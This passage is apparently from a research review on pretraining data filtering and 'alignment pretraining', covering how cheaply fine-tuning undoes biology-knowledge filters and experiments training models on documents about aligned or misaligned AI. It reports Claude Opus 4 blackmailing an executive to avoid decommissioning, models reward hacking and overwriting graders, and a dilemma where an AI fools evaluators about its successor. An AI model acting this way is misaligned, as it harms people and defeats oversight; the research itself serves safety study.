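Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing EleutherAI's filter would cost less than $100. One fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps takes about 10 hours on an H200 chip, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour. At the same price per step, a post-training safeguard that fails after 300 steps costs about $1.50 to undo. Filtering can therefore be more than ten times as resistant as the alternatives and still cost less than $100 to undo.

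The estimate is based on 10,000 steps, which may not be enough to fully restore the missing knowledge, because EleutherAI describes its models as still resistant at that point. Even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500.

Relearning takes little compute because the filter removes only one subject. Pretraining one of EleutherAI's models took about 15,600 hours of chip time, most of which went into language and general knowledge. An attacker keeps that knowledge and has to add only the missing subject, in this case with about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as pretraining used. A larger model may take more compute to restore, but its general abilities would probably also make it more useful to an attacker.

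Obtaining the data could be a much greater obstacle than the computing. The developers of the biology test and papers used in *Deep Ignorance* reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which also covered other subjects. EleutherAI expects that collecting truly dangerous material would require more expertise, but says nobody yet knows how the effort spent on a dataset relates to its value in an attack. For protein models, most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so filtering gives little protection without restrictions on access to the data. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing particular viral families mainly affected predictions for those families. They take some encouragement from this, because their models could not easily reconstruct one family from the others, so restricting a small amount of data might have a real effect.

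### What laboratories have disclosed

According to its *gpt-oss* documentation, OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the pretraining data of two open-weight language models in 2025, using filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. This is a rare public example of a developer reweighting data for safety. Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies suggest that such a cut could eliminate a model's knowledge of some rare facts and leave common ones intact.

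OpenAI then tried to undo its safeguards by adversarially fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with its own training tools. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that the model still did not reach the company's "High" level of biological or cyber risk. This is reassuring about the model, but it isn't evidence that the filter worked, because there was no unfiltered copy for comparison. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the fine-tuned model's results on most of the tests, so an attacker would have gained little by choosing gpt-oss.

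Anthropic did make such a comparison. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering reduced the models' margin above random guessing by 33 per cent, and it preserved useful abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25 per cent and an unfiltered model scored 55, a filtered model would score 45. By the same measure, EleutherAI's strong filter reduced the margin by 42 per cent on multiple-choice questions and eliminated it on the harder test. The two studies used different tests and models, but EleutherAI's figures show how much a filter's apparent success can depend on the format of the questions.

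Developers of biological models have also relied on filtering. Maiwald and colleagues note that the genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the developers of ESM3-open removed many viral proteins. For general-purpose models, EleutherAI complained in August 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering without saying precisely what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot estimate how durable such a filter is, because that depends on what the filter missed.

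### Relearning a fact and redirecting a tendency

EleutherAI also attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out harmful text in general rather than text on a specific subject. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. EleutherAI's explanation is that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests requires none. The idea that models benefit from seeing bad examples would then apply to tendencies but not to technical facts. This is still a hypothesis because the two projects used different models, data and tests.

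A simple calculation shows why the difference could be large. Picking one fact out of 1,000 equally plausible alternatives takes about 10 bits of information. If a subject contains 10,000 such independent facts, a model that has never seen them needs about 100,000 bits, which training on other text can't supply. Switching a model from refusal to compliance takes only one bit in principle, because it can already do both. Real fine-tuning needs more than that, because the model also has to learn when to switch, but the examples don't have to teach it how to comply. This may be why Luo and colleagues could damage a model's safety so easily by rewriting a few of its fine-tuning answers.

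The experiment that put abstracts in the prompt fits this account. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models readily used them when the prompt supplied them, so filtering had not made the models reluctant to help. A developer who wants that reluctance has to train it separately, and reversing it may be much easier than restoring the missing knowledge.

Rathi and Radford nevertheless expect their results to extend to filters aimed at misaligned behaviour, such as those that remove stories about AI systems turning against people, but they did not test this. A model can still learn how deception works from other text, so an attacker or a careless fine-tuning run would only have to make deception the more likely response.

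## Pretraining on documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues at the research group Geodesic tested whether pretraining on text about AI can make a model misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its developers' intentions. They pretrained models on data that differed mainly in its text about AI. They compared filtering out such text with adding documents in which AI systems behave well or badly, and followed the models through post-training.

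### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Pretraining data includes a lot of text about AI, from science fiction about murderous robots to research papers about systems that deceive their developers. If a model's concept of an AI assistant comes partly from this text, stories and warnings about misaligned AI could make the model more likely to be misaligned. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they credit to Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner described the problem as "pretty hypothetical" in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

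The formula for hidden sources makes the idea plausible. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" is far more likely in text about AI than in other text, so an ideal model would rely mainly on text about AI to predict what comes next, even if such text is a small part of the corpus. But a real model would also have to apply what it has read about AI systems in general to its own answers, with no reminder in the prompt, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

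In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training a model on descriptions of reward hacking can change how often it does it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They generated one set of documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another that said Claude never did it. Neither set included worked examples. Before this training, a base version of Claude Haiku hacked in 4.1 per cent of test tasks. Training on the first set raised the rate to 7.2 per cent, and training on the second lowered it to 2.9 per cent.

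Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, and reduced most of the others. But some influence could remain undetected. In a further experiment, models showed very little reward-seeking after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues then trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking, and the models previously trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude became much more reward-seeking than the rest.

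The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about an AI system that deceives its developers, considers the danger small. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like a robot from fiction. It also argues that Anthropic's documents had an unusually strong influence because the model read them in a separate stage at the end, and that even simple post-training removed the tendency. Tice and colleagues' main experiment avoids the problem of a separate stage by spreading its documents throughout pretraining.

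### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Each of the four main models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text. For the filtered model, a keyword search removed documents that named AI companies, used terms such as "large language model", or mentioned an intelligent machine together with a negative word such as "kills". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and extra copies of the remaining documents replaced it. The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems making misaligned choices, and the other's showed them making aligned choices.

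To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Claude based 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. In one dilemma, inspired by *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals in its developers' specification, or make the successor loyal to the model's own values while convincing evaluators that the successor follows the specification. The misaligned option is usually tempting because it would help an AI system pursue almost any goal.

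Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, using only the article questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system makes the aligned choice and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one, in forms such as research papers, news reports and film summaries. Each document describes a situation similar to the one in the question and explains why the AI system made its choice and rejected the alternative. Their instructions forbade quoting the options word for word. Each model trained on synthetic documents received about 2 million tokens of them per article question.

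The two sets of documents cover the same situations in the same formats, so each is a control for the other, a kind of control that *Safety Pretraining* lacked.

### How the base models answered

Each prompt described the model as an AI and instructed it to choose A or B. Midtraining had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the base models could answer in this format. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, half of which listed the options in reverse order.

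| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| With alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, as would always choosing the first option. The unfiltered model's 45 per cent is therefore better described as a weak preference for the aligned option than as a tendency towards misalignment. This model also favoured one position in the list more than the other models did, which pulls its score towards 50 per cent.

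Filtering strengthened the preference for aligned options, as the hypothesis predicts. But the filter was so broad that it also removed technical articles about machine learning and a news report about the military's ethical use of AI, so the improvement may not come only from removing stories about bad AI. Adding documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect than filtering, while adding documents about misaligned AI had almost no effect. Tice and colleagues conclude that including good examples matters more than removing bad ones.

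### What the textbook questions show about generalisation

The alignment documents cut misaligned answers by 79 per cent on the article questions and by 85 per cent on the textbook questions, even though no synthetic documents covered the textbook questions. The model had clearly learned something that applied to new dilemmas, rather than just memorising the right choice for each situation.

But the new dilemmas weren't very different from the old ones. The same model wrote both sets in the same two-option format, and both cover deception, power-seeking and resistance to human control. In the published examples, the aligned option usually has the AI system report something to its overseers or defer to them, often "even though" this has a disadvantage. A model could score well on both sets by learning to expect AI systems to report to humans. That would be useful, but the test can't show whether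 the tendency extends to situations where reporting isn't one of two listed options. OpenAI orders its tests by distance from the training documents, and the textbook questions are only one step away from the article questions.

The aligned option is also easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when instructed to be helpful and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when instructed to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore measure what kind of AI a model expects itself to be more than how well it judges difficult cases. That makes them suitable for testing the hypothesis, but choosing a letter is very different from acting. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for more realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

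Two further experiments used documents that were less like the test questions. One inserted classic novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and the other inserted stories about a virtuous character identified by a newly invented token. Both worked far less well than the targeted documents, even though the rewritten novels totalled 881 million tokens, compared with the 500 million tokens of targeted documents that worked in midtraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that novels consist mostly of plot and scenery, and that small models may not generalise from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes decisions. They also acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

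Personality tests resemble the training documents even less. One set has 8,000 multiple-choice questions, such as how an AI system should respond to someone who wants to destroy a rival's business. Before post-training, the model with alignment documents scored lower than the unfiltered model on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The models hardly differed on five broader traits, such as agreeableness and openness, and post-training removed most of the differences between them. These results suggest that the documents have a fairly narrow effect on how the model handles the dilemmas AI safety researchers write about, rather than changing its character in general.

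### After post-training

All four models then had the same post-training, based on the Olmo 3 recipe, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions. For the last column, the models had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to be "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

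| Model | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| With misalignment documents | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| With alignment documents | 9% | 13% | 9% |

With the system prompt, the model trained on alignment documents chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The gap was nearly as large on the textbook questions (7 against 31 per cent), so the effect persisted after this post-training.

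However, this post-training was a fairly easy test of whether the documents' effect would last. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text, while the dilemmas concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI system itself. With only "You are an AI assistant" as the system prompt, the condition closest to the base models' test, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 41 per cent of the time. Post-training had taught it little about these dilemmas, so there was little to overwrite the effect of the documents. Tice and colleagues also blame the mismatch between the safety examples and the dilemmas for the slight rise from 9 to 13 per cent in the model with alignment documents.

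The result is still relevant to gaps in post-training, but it doesn't show how much the documents would add to post-training aimed at the same risks. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters, which wasn't trained on this project's alignment documents, chose the misaligned option 15 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 13 per cent with one. The comparison is loose because that model was much more capable and had more training of other kinds, including reinforcement learning, but it shows that ordinary training can reach similar scores on these questions.

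### Why the misalignment documents seemed to help

The model trained on misalignment documents had the worst score before post-training but a better score than the unfiltered model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress, the same explanation Li and colleagues gave for their 4chan experiments. The misalignment documents also discuss the option the AI system rejected, which could help a model tell good choices from bad ones.

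The model's rate of misaligned choices had already fallen sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though misalignment documents still made up about 1 per cent of its data. The researchers have no explanation for the drop and found no obvious error in their setup.

With the helpful-and-harmless system prompt, misalignment documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices by about 13 points compared with the unfiltered model, and alignment documents lowered it by about 24. Less of the improvement from alignment documents should therefore be credited to the good behaviour in them, since about half of it also occurred when the AI systems in the documents behaved badly. The other half is better evidence that the model picked up its behaviour from the AI systems in the documents, because both models were trained on documents about the same dilemmas.

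### Inserting the documents late

Spreading documents through pretraining requires training a new model from scratch, which costs about $35,000 even for a model this small. To test a cheaper approach, Tice and colleagues inserted about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage afterwards that mixed them with an equal amount of replayed midtraining data. The next table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions after post-training, with no system prompt. The unfiltered model's rate was 45 per cent before post-training and 34.9 per cent after.

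| Time of insertion | Synthetic tokens | Alignment documents, before → after post-training | Misalignment documents, before → after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% → 13.2% | 51% → 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% → 24.2% | 67% → 44.6% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% → 15.2% | 74% → 45.7% |

Inserting alignment documents at the very end worked almost as well as inserting them throughout, with one eleventh as many tokens. Spreading the same amount through midtraining was only about half as effective without a system prompt, though it did better with one. No one has explained why midtraining worked less well than the stage just after it.

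Inserting the documents late changed the base models most, but a large part of that change disappeared in post-training. The model that was trained on alignment documents last went from 1 to 15 per cent, a slightly worse result than when the documents were inserted throughout.

Misalignment documents had a much stronger effect when they appeared late in training than when they appeared early. Before post-training, the late documents raised misaligned choices on the textbook questions to between 60 and 68 per cent, well above chance. After post-training, the models were still worse than the unfiltered one. This is the best evidence in the paper for self-fulfilling misalignment. It also partly supports the AI Futures Project's view, because the harmful effect depended on training on concentrated misalignment documents near the end, and ordinary web text doesn't provide that concentration.

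The researchers trained each model only once, and their error bars cover only differences between versions of the prompt, so the 2-point gap between 13.2 and 15.2 per cent could easily be due to chance. The main effect is more secure because it appeared repeatedly. Six models, including versions built on filtered text, were trained on alignment documents at various stages, and all six ended with lower rates than every model in the experiment that was not trained on those documents. The six models shared some of their training, so they are not six independent trials.

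Alignment documents also lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability, from 49 per cent to 45 per cent when they were inserted throughout training and to 47 per cent with either kind of late insertion. Some scores fell much further. Physical common sense, for example, dropped from 66 to 55 per cent with insertion throughout. Misalignment documents inserted throughout lowered the average to 46 per cent, so the cause is probably the synthetic text rather than its moral content. Each model was trained only once, so random variation may also have contributed.

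Geodesic has since said, in *announcing geodesic research*, that it is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job" and lets it work with larger models that others have pretrained.

### Further training on ordinary tasks

Tice and colleagues also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning would bring back the base models' behaviour, as Ji and colleagues' idea of elasticity predicts. They trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same as at the end of post-training, regardless of its pretraining data.

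An earlier draft reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of similar training, the unfiltered model and the one with misalignment documents seemed to return to their original rates, while the others stayed aligned. The researchers dropped this claim when the larger test did not reproduce it, so it no longer counts as evidence that good pretraining protects a model as the effects of post-training fade.

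The larger test shows that the effect survives benign fine-tuning, but this is a much easier test than training that rewards bad behaviour, because Python exercises don't reward a model for changing its choices about deception. The result is still mildly encouraging, since fine-tuning on arithmetic weakened refusals in *Safety Pretraining*.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misaligned in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice may start recommending crime or dictatorship. One explanation is that the model infers from the bad advice what kind of assistant it is. If so, pretraining on thousands of documents about trustworthy AI systems might make it less likely to infer that it is a harmful one.

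Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They asked the models open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. All four models became misaligned on all three datasets, and no pretraining mixture consistently did better than the others. After the financial training, the model with alignment documents answered a question about ruling the world by recommending "absolute censorship".

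The odds formula may explain why the documents offered so little protection. On the textbook questions, they had cut the odds of a misaligned answer about tenfold. If each example of bad advice raised those odds by 5 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, about 48 examples would cancel the benefit. This is only a rough guide, because the questions and the bad advice concern different situations, but it shows that a large improvement on a test can come with very little resistance to bad advice.

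A more targeted attempt also failed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents which taught that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, in the hope that a model with this belief would not become more broadly misaligned if it later learned to hack. The model adopted the belief, defended it in debates and under adversarial prompts, and described its own hacks more favourably. Even so, it developed emergent misalignment when it learned to hack. The documents had changed what the model said it believed but not how it generalised from its own behaviour. Inoculation prompting, which adds instructions to the training prompts that present hacking as acceptable, did work. It kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

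Members of Geodesic are now looking for documents that offer more protection. O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, says the group wants a model's good character to withstand post-training that accidentally favours a bad one. In a follow-up, Young and colleagues midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about AI systems that are aligned except in a special mode, marked by a new token, where they can be misaligned. They report that this let them control where misalignment generalised. The aim is to confine any bad behaviour that survives training to a mode that users never see.

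### The objection to filtering AI discourse

When Geodesic first posted its results online, one reader objected that filtering out text about AI could do harm that the dilemmas would not reveal. That text contains most of the information about which AI actions people consider good or bad. A model that had never read about reward hacking might hack less often at first. But if it discovered hacking during reinforcement learning, it would have less context for understanding what it was doing, so it might be more likely to become misaligned and less likely to correct itself.

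The authors replied that they did not expect to recommend such filtering either. They feared it would leave models with a very poor understanding of AI risk, making them less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers and the public. They preferred to keep the text and add good examples, and the reader was more supportive of that approach.

Some of Tice and colleagues' results fit the objection. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism and other negative traits, and its answers were closer to random guessing. They suspect that it had not learned how an AI system should behave. However, the filtered model was not consistently more prone to emergent misalignment than the other models. One might expect it to be if missing context made a model misinterpret its own behaviour. That test used bad advice instead of reward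 hacking, so it doesn't settle the question.

Once a model had been trained on alignment documents, filtering added little benefit to justify the loss of knowledge. When the documents were inserted throughout pretraining, filtering lowered misaligned choices from 9 to 4 per cent before post-training. After post-training, the filtered model made slightly more misaligned choices than the unfiltered one without a system prompt (16 against 13 per cent) and slightly fewer with the helpful-and-harmless prompt (7 against 9 per cent). The researchers still see a case for removing a few kinds of text, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being watched.

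## Two laboratories test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Geodesic's post-training ended with DPO, so its models never went through reinforcement learning, which could easily change the result. Reinforcement learning can make a minor habit from pretraining dominant, as it did with answer formats in *Echo Chamber*, or replace it with whatever earns the reward. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained models on documents about AI behaviour and then tracked their behaviour during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that the behaviour shown in the documents made little difference, except on questions that closely resembled the documents. Anthropic found a large and lasting improvement in a scenario unrelated to its documents.

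### OpenAI's three runs

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 alignment documents (about 340 million tokens) from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on the same number of misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this stage. Unlike Geodesic, OpenAI did not mix ordinary text in with the documents.

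All three copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened the documents' effect or interfered with it. This avoids the problem in *Safety Pretraining*, where refusal training hid the differences between models, but it also makes the experiment less realistic, since a developer would normally add safety training before releasing a model. The three models scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

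OpenAI tested the models on material at increasing distances from the documents, and had them reason in writing before each answer or action.

| Test | Alignment documents compared with misalignment documents | Model without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used to write the documents | Clearly better | In between |
| Textbook questions on AI safety | Better, by a smaller margin | In between |
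| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, better on one, worse on one | Never better than either |
| Agent tests | Better on some, worse on others | No significant difference on average |

Even on the questions used to write the documents, the gaps were smaller than Geodesic's, and all three models chose the aligned option much more often. Reinforcement learning did not steadily shrink the gaps. Scores stayed level or fell slightly for the model with alignment documents and the model without documents, while the score of the model with misalignment documents rose and then fell.

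### Exposure to the topic or to good behaviour

The chat tests were very unlike the documents. One measured compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. In another, the models wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, selected because they tended to provoke deception, and a separate model checked their reasoning for signs of deceit. Models trained on film outlines about honest AI monitors were no more honest in these conversations than models trained on outlines about dishonest monitors.

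In one of the two exceptions, a blackmail scenario, the model trained on alignment documents behaved better than the one trained on misalignment documents. In the other, a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in twelve fields such as health and law, the model trained on misalignment documents did better. This benchmark scores answers for qualities such as concern for long-term outcomes and respect for people's ability to choose.

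Models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high as the model trained without them on all seven chat tests, and much higher on the blackmail scenario and the trade-off benchmark. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment made the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved. Geodesic's misalignment documents had also helped when inserted throughout pretraining.

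The improvement may have other explanations. Documents about AI systems under observation could make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, which would raise its scores without changing how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI says future work should control for this. The model without the documents was also trained on 340 million fewer tokens, and no model was trained on the same amount of neutral text. Some of the improvement might therefore come from extra training of any kind, although it is hard to see why unrelated text would reduce blackmail.

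In the agent tests, the models used tools or wrote code. Some tests came from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, and measured how often a model secretly broke rules or underperformed on purpose. Others used programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly, so any model that passed had cheated. The model with alignment documents did best on tests of collusion between agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking a long document. With so many separate tests, chance would produce a few wins and losses.

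OpenAI observes that, on tests far from the documents, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did. It attributes the missing difference on these tests mainly to their distance from the documents. If the documents only ever affected questions like those they were written from, reinforcement learning had no general improvement in the model's character to erase. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how narrowly these documents generalise than about how durable a broader effect would be.

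### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

Anthropic's experiments grew out of its attempt to explain Claude 4's behaviour in a similar blackmail scenario. The model handles a company's email. It learns that the company is about to decommission it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs. In a sample of the reasoning behind such threats, the model calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and decides that its assigned goal of serving American interests justifies it.

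Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give several reasons for attributing the misbehaviour to the pretraining prior. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without agentic tools, so the model had seen few examples of how to behave in a situation like this. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that when the company ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. If that training had been accidentally rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

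In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI system a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI character in such a story would. The name "Claude" brings back some of the character that safety training shaped, but the model still misbehaved quite often under that name.

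This shows that the effect of safety training depended partly on a name, but not where the behaviour under other names came from. Pretraining stories are one possible source, but training on agentic tasks could also have taught the model to pursue a goal whatever the consequences, and a different name might merely weaken the restraint on that habit.

Kutasov and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the prior itself. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act on good principles, then fine-tuned it on general chat. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations, and they were meant to change the model's expectations of AI systems in general, not only of Claude. The model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had the same fine-tuning without the stories. This is good evidence that changing the prior can change behaviour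 in a situation that later training doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original failure, because the stories could have reduced misbehaviour without reversing its cause.

### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic then made the documents more specific. It has published a constitution for Claude, a long document that describes how the model should think, behave and weigh its priorities. Claude wrote most of the training text about this constitution, in five stages.

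1. Generate about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts.
2. Divide these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
3. Draft several documents of each subtype with the constitution at hand.
4. Have a new copy of Claude criticise and rewrite each draft.
5. Score the results for consistency with the constitution and discard the poor ones.

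Some of the documents criticise the constitution, but none may quote Claude violating it. Anthropic supplemented the documents with fictional stories that describe a character's reasons and inner life as well as its actions. About 12,000 of the stories show an AI system with good "mental health", for example one that sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

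Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Another mixture, of more than 300 million tokens, lowered it from over 60 to 25 per cent, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. These figures come from models that had received only general fine-tuning after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning.

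A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of documents. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the text. But the models were also trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved each of the three scores independently.

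The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". The documents had changed what they said about Claude more than what they said about themselves. This gap remained when the fine-tuning included good examples of the assistant following the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. In the terms of *The Persona Selection Model*, the model had learned about a character called Claude but did not always answer as that character. The effect of the name on sabotage fits this account. It also suggests that a prompt that makes the model act less like the Claude character might make it follow what the documents taught less closely.

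Anthropic tried many mixtures and developed those that scored well, partly on the blackmail test. The final figure of 19 per cent may therefore be slightly too low, even though the documents were unrelated to the scenario. More importantly, the comparison model was trained on none of these documents. In OpenAI's experiments, even documents about badly behaved AI reduced blackmail, so some of Anthropic's fall from 65 to 19 per cent might have occurred with almost any text about AI ethics. But OpenAI's alignment documents reduced blackmail more than its misalignment documents did, so the behaviour the documents describe probably accounts for part of the fall.

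### Four models and a reward for harmlessness

To test whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models.

| Version | Constitution documents | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and agentic tasks, with a little safety data |
| 2 | Yes | The same as version 1 |
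| 3 | Yes | High-quality data on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tracked their scores on agentic scenarios such as blackmail, on questions about the constitution, and on an automated assessment for many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in behaving well and in avoiding misbehaviour. The version without documents also improved, which is another reason to doubt that this kind of training had caused the blackmail.

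Only the comparison between versions 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the documents. Versions 3 and 4 also had different fine-tuning, and no version had the better fine-tuning without the documents. The experiment therefore can't show how much the documents would add for a developer who had already improved the fine-tuning data.

A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the more basic objection that Anthropic used only rewards for harmlessness, whereas a commercial model also learns from rewards for helpfulness and for completing difficult tasks. The commenter argued that Claude had blackmailed people to be helpful. The sample reasoning about American interests gives this some support, since the model justifies blackmail by the goal it has been given. Rewards for completing tasks could strengthen such reasoning, while rewards for harmlessness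 push every version in the same direction as the documents.

Even so, the lead's survival is a meaningful result, because training that taught all four versions to behave perfectly would have closed the gap. The size of the remaining gap matters as much as its existence, and the odds formula for hidden sources gives an idea of what to expect. Blackmail rates of 65 and 19 per cent correspond to odds of about 1.86 and 0.23, a ratio of nearly 8. If harmlessness training divided both odds by 10, the rates would fall to about 16 and 2 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 46 points to 13 even though the ratio of the odds stayed the same.

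Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it. They describe the documents as an addition to good reinforcement learning, not a substitute for it.

### What could explain the difference

The two experiments used similar amounts of text, so the number of tokens is an unlikely explanation. They differ in almost everything else.

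| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | AI systems choosing between two options in specific dilemmas | Discussion of Claude's constitution, and stories about AI systems that follow it |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | Over 300 million tokens |
| Comparison models | Misalignment documents, and no documents | No documents |
| Fine-tuning in between | Reasoning tasks, with no safety data | General chat and agentic tasks, with some safety data |
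| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for correct answers | Rewards for harmlessness |
| Main tests | Multiple-choice questions, seven chat tests, agent tests | Blackmail and similar scenarios, constitution questions, automated assessment |

The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest, because the one scenario that both companies used gave similar results. OpenAI ran a slightly adapted version of the blackmail scenario and found that alignment and misalignment documents both helped, but alignment documents helped more. That advantage disappeared in its other tests. Anthropic's scores improved not only on blackmail but also on its automated assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour. If it had reported only blackmail, the choice of tests might explain nearly all of the disagreement.

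The content of the documents could well explain the rest. OpenAI's documents describe many separate AI systems, each making one choice. A model could learn from them that AI monitors in stories report security flaws, which has little bearing on a conversation about health or law. Anthropic's documents describe one character, Claude, from many angles, and the model later answers users under that name. It may therefore be more likely to apply what it learns about Claude to its own behaviour. The name can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 14 million tokens of stories were meant to work outside the Claude character and still reduced misbehaviour. The presence of reasons can't be the whole explanation either, since OpenAI's documents also explain why the AI system rejected the alternative.

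Work at a third company supports the idea that the content and quality of the documents matter. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini model with good traits, then training it on chat examples of those traits. The researchers got no positive results for weeks, and early versions often damaged the model's abilities. Their first successful documents taught the model to list the traits but not to display them reliably in conversation. Better documents improved behaviour on most of four tests unlike the training data. The researchers credit several changes, including planning what each document should show and why, and describing the traits more fully, including how to trade them off, but they didn't test these changes one at a time. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning.

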